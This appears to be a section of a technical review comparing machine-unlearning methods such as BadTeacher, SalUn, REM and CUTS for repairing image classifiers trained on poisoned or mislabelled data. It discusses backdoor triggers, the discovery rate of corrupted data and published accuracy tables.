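### The tests of 2024

Goel and colleagues introduced two kinds of corruption. The first was a poisoning attack, in which they added a small white patch, covering 0.3% of the pixels, to the bottom-right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to class zero ("aeroplane"). A model trained on these images learns to classify any picture with the patch as an aeroplane. This learned behaviour is called a *backdoor*, and the patch is its *trigger*.

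The second was *interclass confusion*. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, or half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100, without changing the pictures.

They then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples. They measured accuracy against the correct labels on new test images that had the patch or came from the two confused classes. They tested BadTeacher, SCRUB, finetuning on the retain set, selective synaptic dampening and full retraining, but not Amnesiac or SalUn.

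Retraining did not repair the poisoned models at all until the owner had found at least 80% of the poison, even though only 1% of the training data was poisoned. On interclass confusion, retraining worked steadily better as the owner found more of the corrupted data. BadTeacher did poorly on both. Selective synaptic dampening removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points and did not help with interclass confusion. No method handled both kinds of corruption well when 80% or less had been found.

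BadTeacher did little harm to accuracy on other images, which rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. But it was slow, taking 33 minutes compared with 50 for retraining, far short of the 70-fold saving reported in its own paper. Goel and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, a quarter as many as the original training on CIFAR-10, and each step also needs the teachers' outputs.

They also tested poisoning on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans with two classes. In a two-class task, an owner who knows that a label is wrong also knows the correct one. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answer, improved a lot. BadTeacher still did poorly until most of the poison had been found, because its target lies halfway between the two classes. The Amnesiac rule would give every identified scan its correct label here, so it might do well on those scans.

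Settings are hard to choose because the model's owner may not know the correct labels. Goel and colleagues gave equal weight to validation accuracy and to the share of the forget set whose predicted class had changed. The second measure would count a change from "ship" to "frog" as a success whether or not "frog" is correct.

### How BadTeacher teaches the poison back

Goel and colleagues blame BadTeacher's failure on its random targets, which conflict with the aim of restoring correct answers. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, agree that an untrained teacher is unlikely to guide the model back to a poisoned image's correct class. They add that undiscovered poisoned images in the retain set reintroduce the trigger.

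BadTeacher's loss makes this worse. The competent teacher, which the student copies on the retain set, also has the backdoor. If the retain set contains an undiscovered picture of a dog with the white patch, the teacher classifies it as "aeroplane" with high confidence, and the student learns to do the same. Correcting the labels in the retain set would not help, because the loss never uses them.

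A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the network responds only to the patch, every poisoned image counts equally, and the owner has found a share $a$ of them. The average target for the patch is then

$$p_{\text{aeroplane}} = (1-a) + \frac{a}{10}, \qquad p_k = \frac{a}{10}\ \text{ for every other class}$$

With random wrong labels, aeroplane gets $1-a$ and every other class $a/9$.

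| Share of poison found | BadTeacher, aeroplane | BadTeacher, each other class | Random labels, aeroplane | Random labels, each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |

Under BadTeacher, aeroplane stays the most probable class until the owner has found all the poison. With random labels, it stays the most probable until the owner has found 90% of it. A real network also uses the rest of the picture, so these figures don't predict actual accuracy. But they suggest that Amnesiac and SalUn would also have trouble when the owner has found only some of the poison, because they train on the undiscovered images with the attacker's label.

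BadTeacher could also preserve some interclass confusion even if the owner found every swapped label. The original model may give some probability to "dog" even for correctly labelled cats, and the student copies that.

### How much has been found, and how alike it is

The 2024 tests varied the share of corrupted data that the owner had found. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) calls this share the *discovery rate* and adds a second dimension, *regularity*, which is how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. Regularity is low for random labelling mistakes, intermediate for interclass confusion and high for a poison trigger.

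The harm from undiscovered images depends on the type of corruption. A few undiscovered images with the same patch are enough to teach a network the trigger, which then works on any picture, whereas an undiscovered cat labelled "ship" mostly affects the prediction for that one cat. This explains why retraining fails abruptly on poisoned data, while its performance declines more gradually on other corruption.

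Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues tested methods at three levels of regularity and ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. They measured how many of the corrupted training images the model classified correctly afterwards. These are averages over all thirty combinations:

| Method | CIFAR-10, full-size ResNet-9 | CIFAR-10, half-size ResNet-9 | SVHN, vision transformer | Imagenette, half-size ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
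| No unlearning | 15.2% | 35.3% | 59.4% | 31.0% |
| BadTeacher | 31.2% | 46.2% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Retraining on the retain set | 44.1% | 53.6% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 52.0% | 64.0% | 80.3% | 51.4% |
| REM | 65.4% | 81.2% | 84.7% | 76.0% |

BadTeacher always improved on doing nothing, but by less than two points on the vision transformer, and it always did worse than retraining. It was also the slowest unlearning method timed, taking about a quarter of the original training time, compared with a tenth for REM. Gradient ascent uses no retain data, so it can't teach the model the undiscovered corruption again. It did surprisingly well on average but failed badly on some tasks.

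The half-size network had memorised fewer of the wrong labels to begin with, which is why every method scored higher on it.

REM makes the network relearn the corruption in new neurons that can then be deleted. It first adds these neurons, untrained. It then applies a gentler method related to gradient ascent to the identified examples until the old part of the network no longer predicts their wrong labels. This step reduces accuracy, so REM next trains on all the data to restore it. During this training, every image passes through the old network and a small selection of the new neurons. All the identified corrupted images share the same selection, so those neurons become the easiest place to store the corruption, including some from images that nobody has identified. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons. In a test with half the poison identified, the share of corrupted images on which the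 old part of the network still gave the attacker's answer fell from 99% to about 10%.

### Random labels in reverse

A model's owner may no longer have the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the owner knows only the type of corruption and can imitate it on other images. For random labelling mistakes, this means giving those images random labels.

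Their method, CUTS, finetunes the model on these images, which makes it worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_o - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta_o)$$

If finetuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and $\alpha$ is 2, the repaired weight is 0.44. CUTS recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels and almost eliminated backdoors. Amnesiac trains towards random labels to break an association, whereas CUTS uses them to find the direction in the weights that makes the model less accurate.

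### Correcting noisy labels

The most direct test of random labels and SalUn for repair is *Forget or Fine-tune?*, from August 2026. It compares them with gradient ascent, finetuning on the retain set, and MUNBa, which balances the forget and retain gradients as if the two aims were bargaining. The main tests assume that the owner has identified all the wrong labels. Each method ran for ten epochs on ResNet-18 with fixed settings, and the results are test accuracies:

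| Dataset and wrong labels | Finetuning | Random labels | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 92.05% | 92.33% | 92.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 87.93% | 88.97% | 88.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 76.79% | 76.07% | 76.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% swapped with similar classes | 92.79% | 92.39% | 92.58% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random | 36.48% | 32.09% | 30.70% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% dependent on the image | 61.43% | 65.08% | 64.70% |
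| CIFAR-100, 50% dependent on the image | 62.62% | 63.92% | 63.37% |
| Food-101N, about 20% real mistakes | 72.84% | 73.10% | 72.86% |

Random labelling and SalUn were usually within half a point of each other, so SalUn's mask made little difference. Their lead over finetuning was small on CIFAR-10 and largest when the label errors depended on what the image looked like. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong in this way, random labelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes, while retraining took 15.10.

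On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with mistakes from real data collection, the original model scored 71.30% and the retrained one 74.19%. Random labelling recovered 1.8 points of that 2.9-point difference and took 41 minutes instead of 422, but each method was run only once.

When the label errors are random, random labelling replaces one arbitrary label with another, so the new dataset is about as noisy as the old one. The benefit therefore depends on having enough clean images and on stopping early, while the old associations are fading and the new ones are still weak. With 80% of the labels wrong, both relabelling methods fell behind finetuning, and MUNBa did best on CIFAR-10 with 79.73%.

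Finding only some of the corrupted data was less of a problem with random mistakes than with poison. Even partial identification helped, and accuracy rose steadily for finetuning, SalUn and MUNBa as the identified share of mistakes went from 25% to 100%. This fits the account of regularity, since random mistakes have no common trigger. The test did not include random labelling.

Another test replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images under arbitrary labels. The original model scored 95.11%, the retrained one 93.77%, SalUn 91.86% and random labelling 90.46%. The paper concludes that unlearning can be counterproductive when the bad images belong to none of the model's classes.

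Some of the figures behind this conclusion look doubtful. The original model also scored exactly 95.11% when 60% of the images were replaced. Retraining gave 90.98% in that case but only 75.64% when 30% of the images were foreign and another 30% had wrong labels, although about 20,000 clean images should have remained in both cases.

### Which version of SalUn was tested

*Forget or Fine-tune?* describes SalUn as gradient ascent on the weights that matter most to the forget set, combined with ordinary training of the other weights on the retain set. The original SalUn instead gives the forget set random labels, and the forget and retain losses both update the same selected weights. Fan and colleagues combined gradient ascent with the mask that selects these weights only as a side experiment.

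Despite this description, the paper probably ran the relabelling version of SalUn. Elsewhere, it groups SalUn with the relabelling methods. It also used a learning rate of 0.013 for SalUn, citing the official protocol, but only 0.0001 for plain gradient ascent, to stop it from diverging. Fan and colleagues searched rates up to 0.05 for SalUn but no higher than 0.001 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent at 0.013 would probably have damaged the model badly, yet SalUn's results are almost the same as those of random labelling. The code had not been released when the paper appeared, so which version it ran remains unconfirmed.

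The tests also report only overall test accuracy, not how many of the mislabelled training images the repaired models classified correctly. They are therefore only indirect evidence that relabelling restores the right answer for those images.
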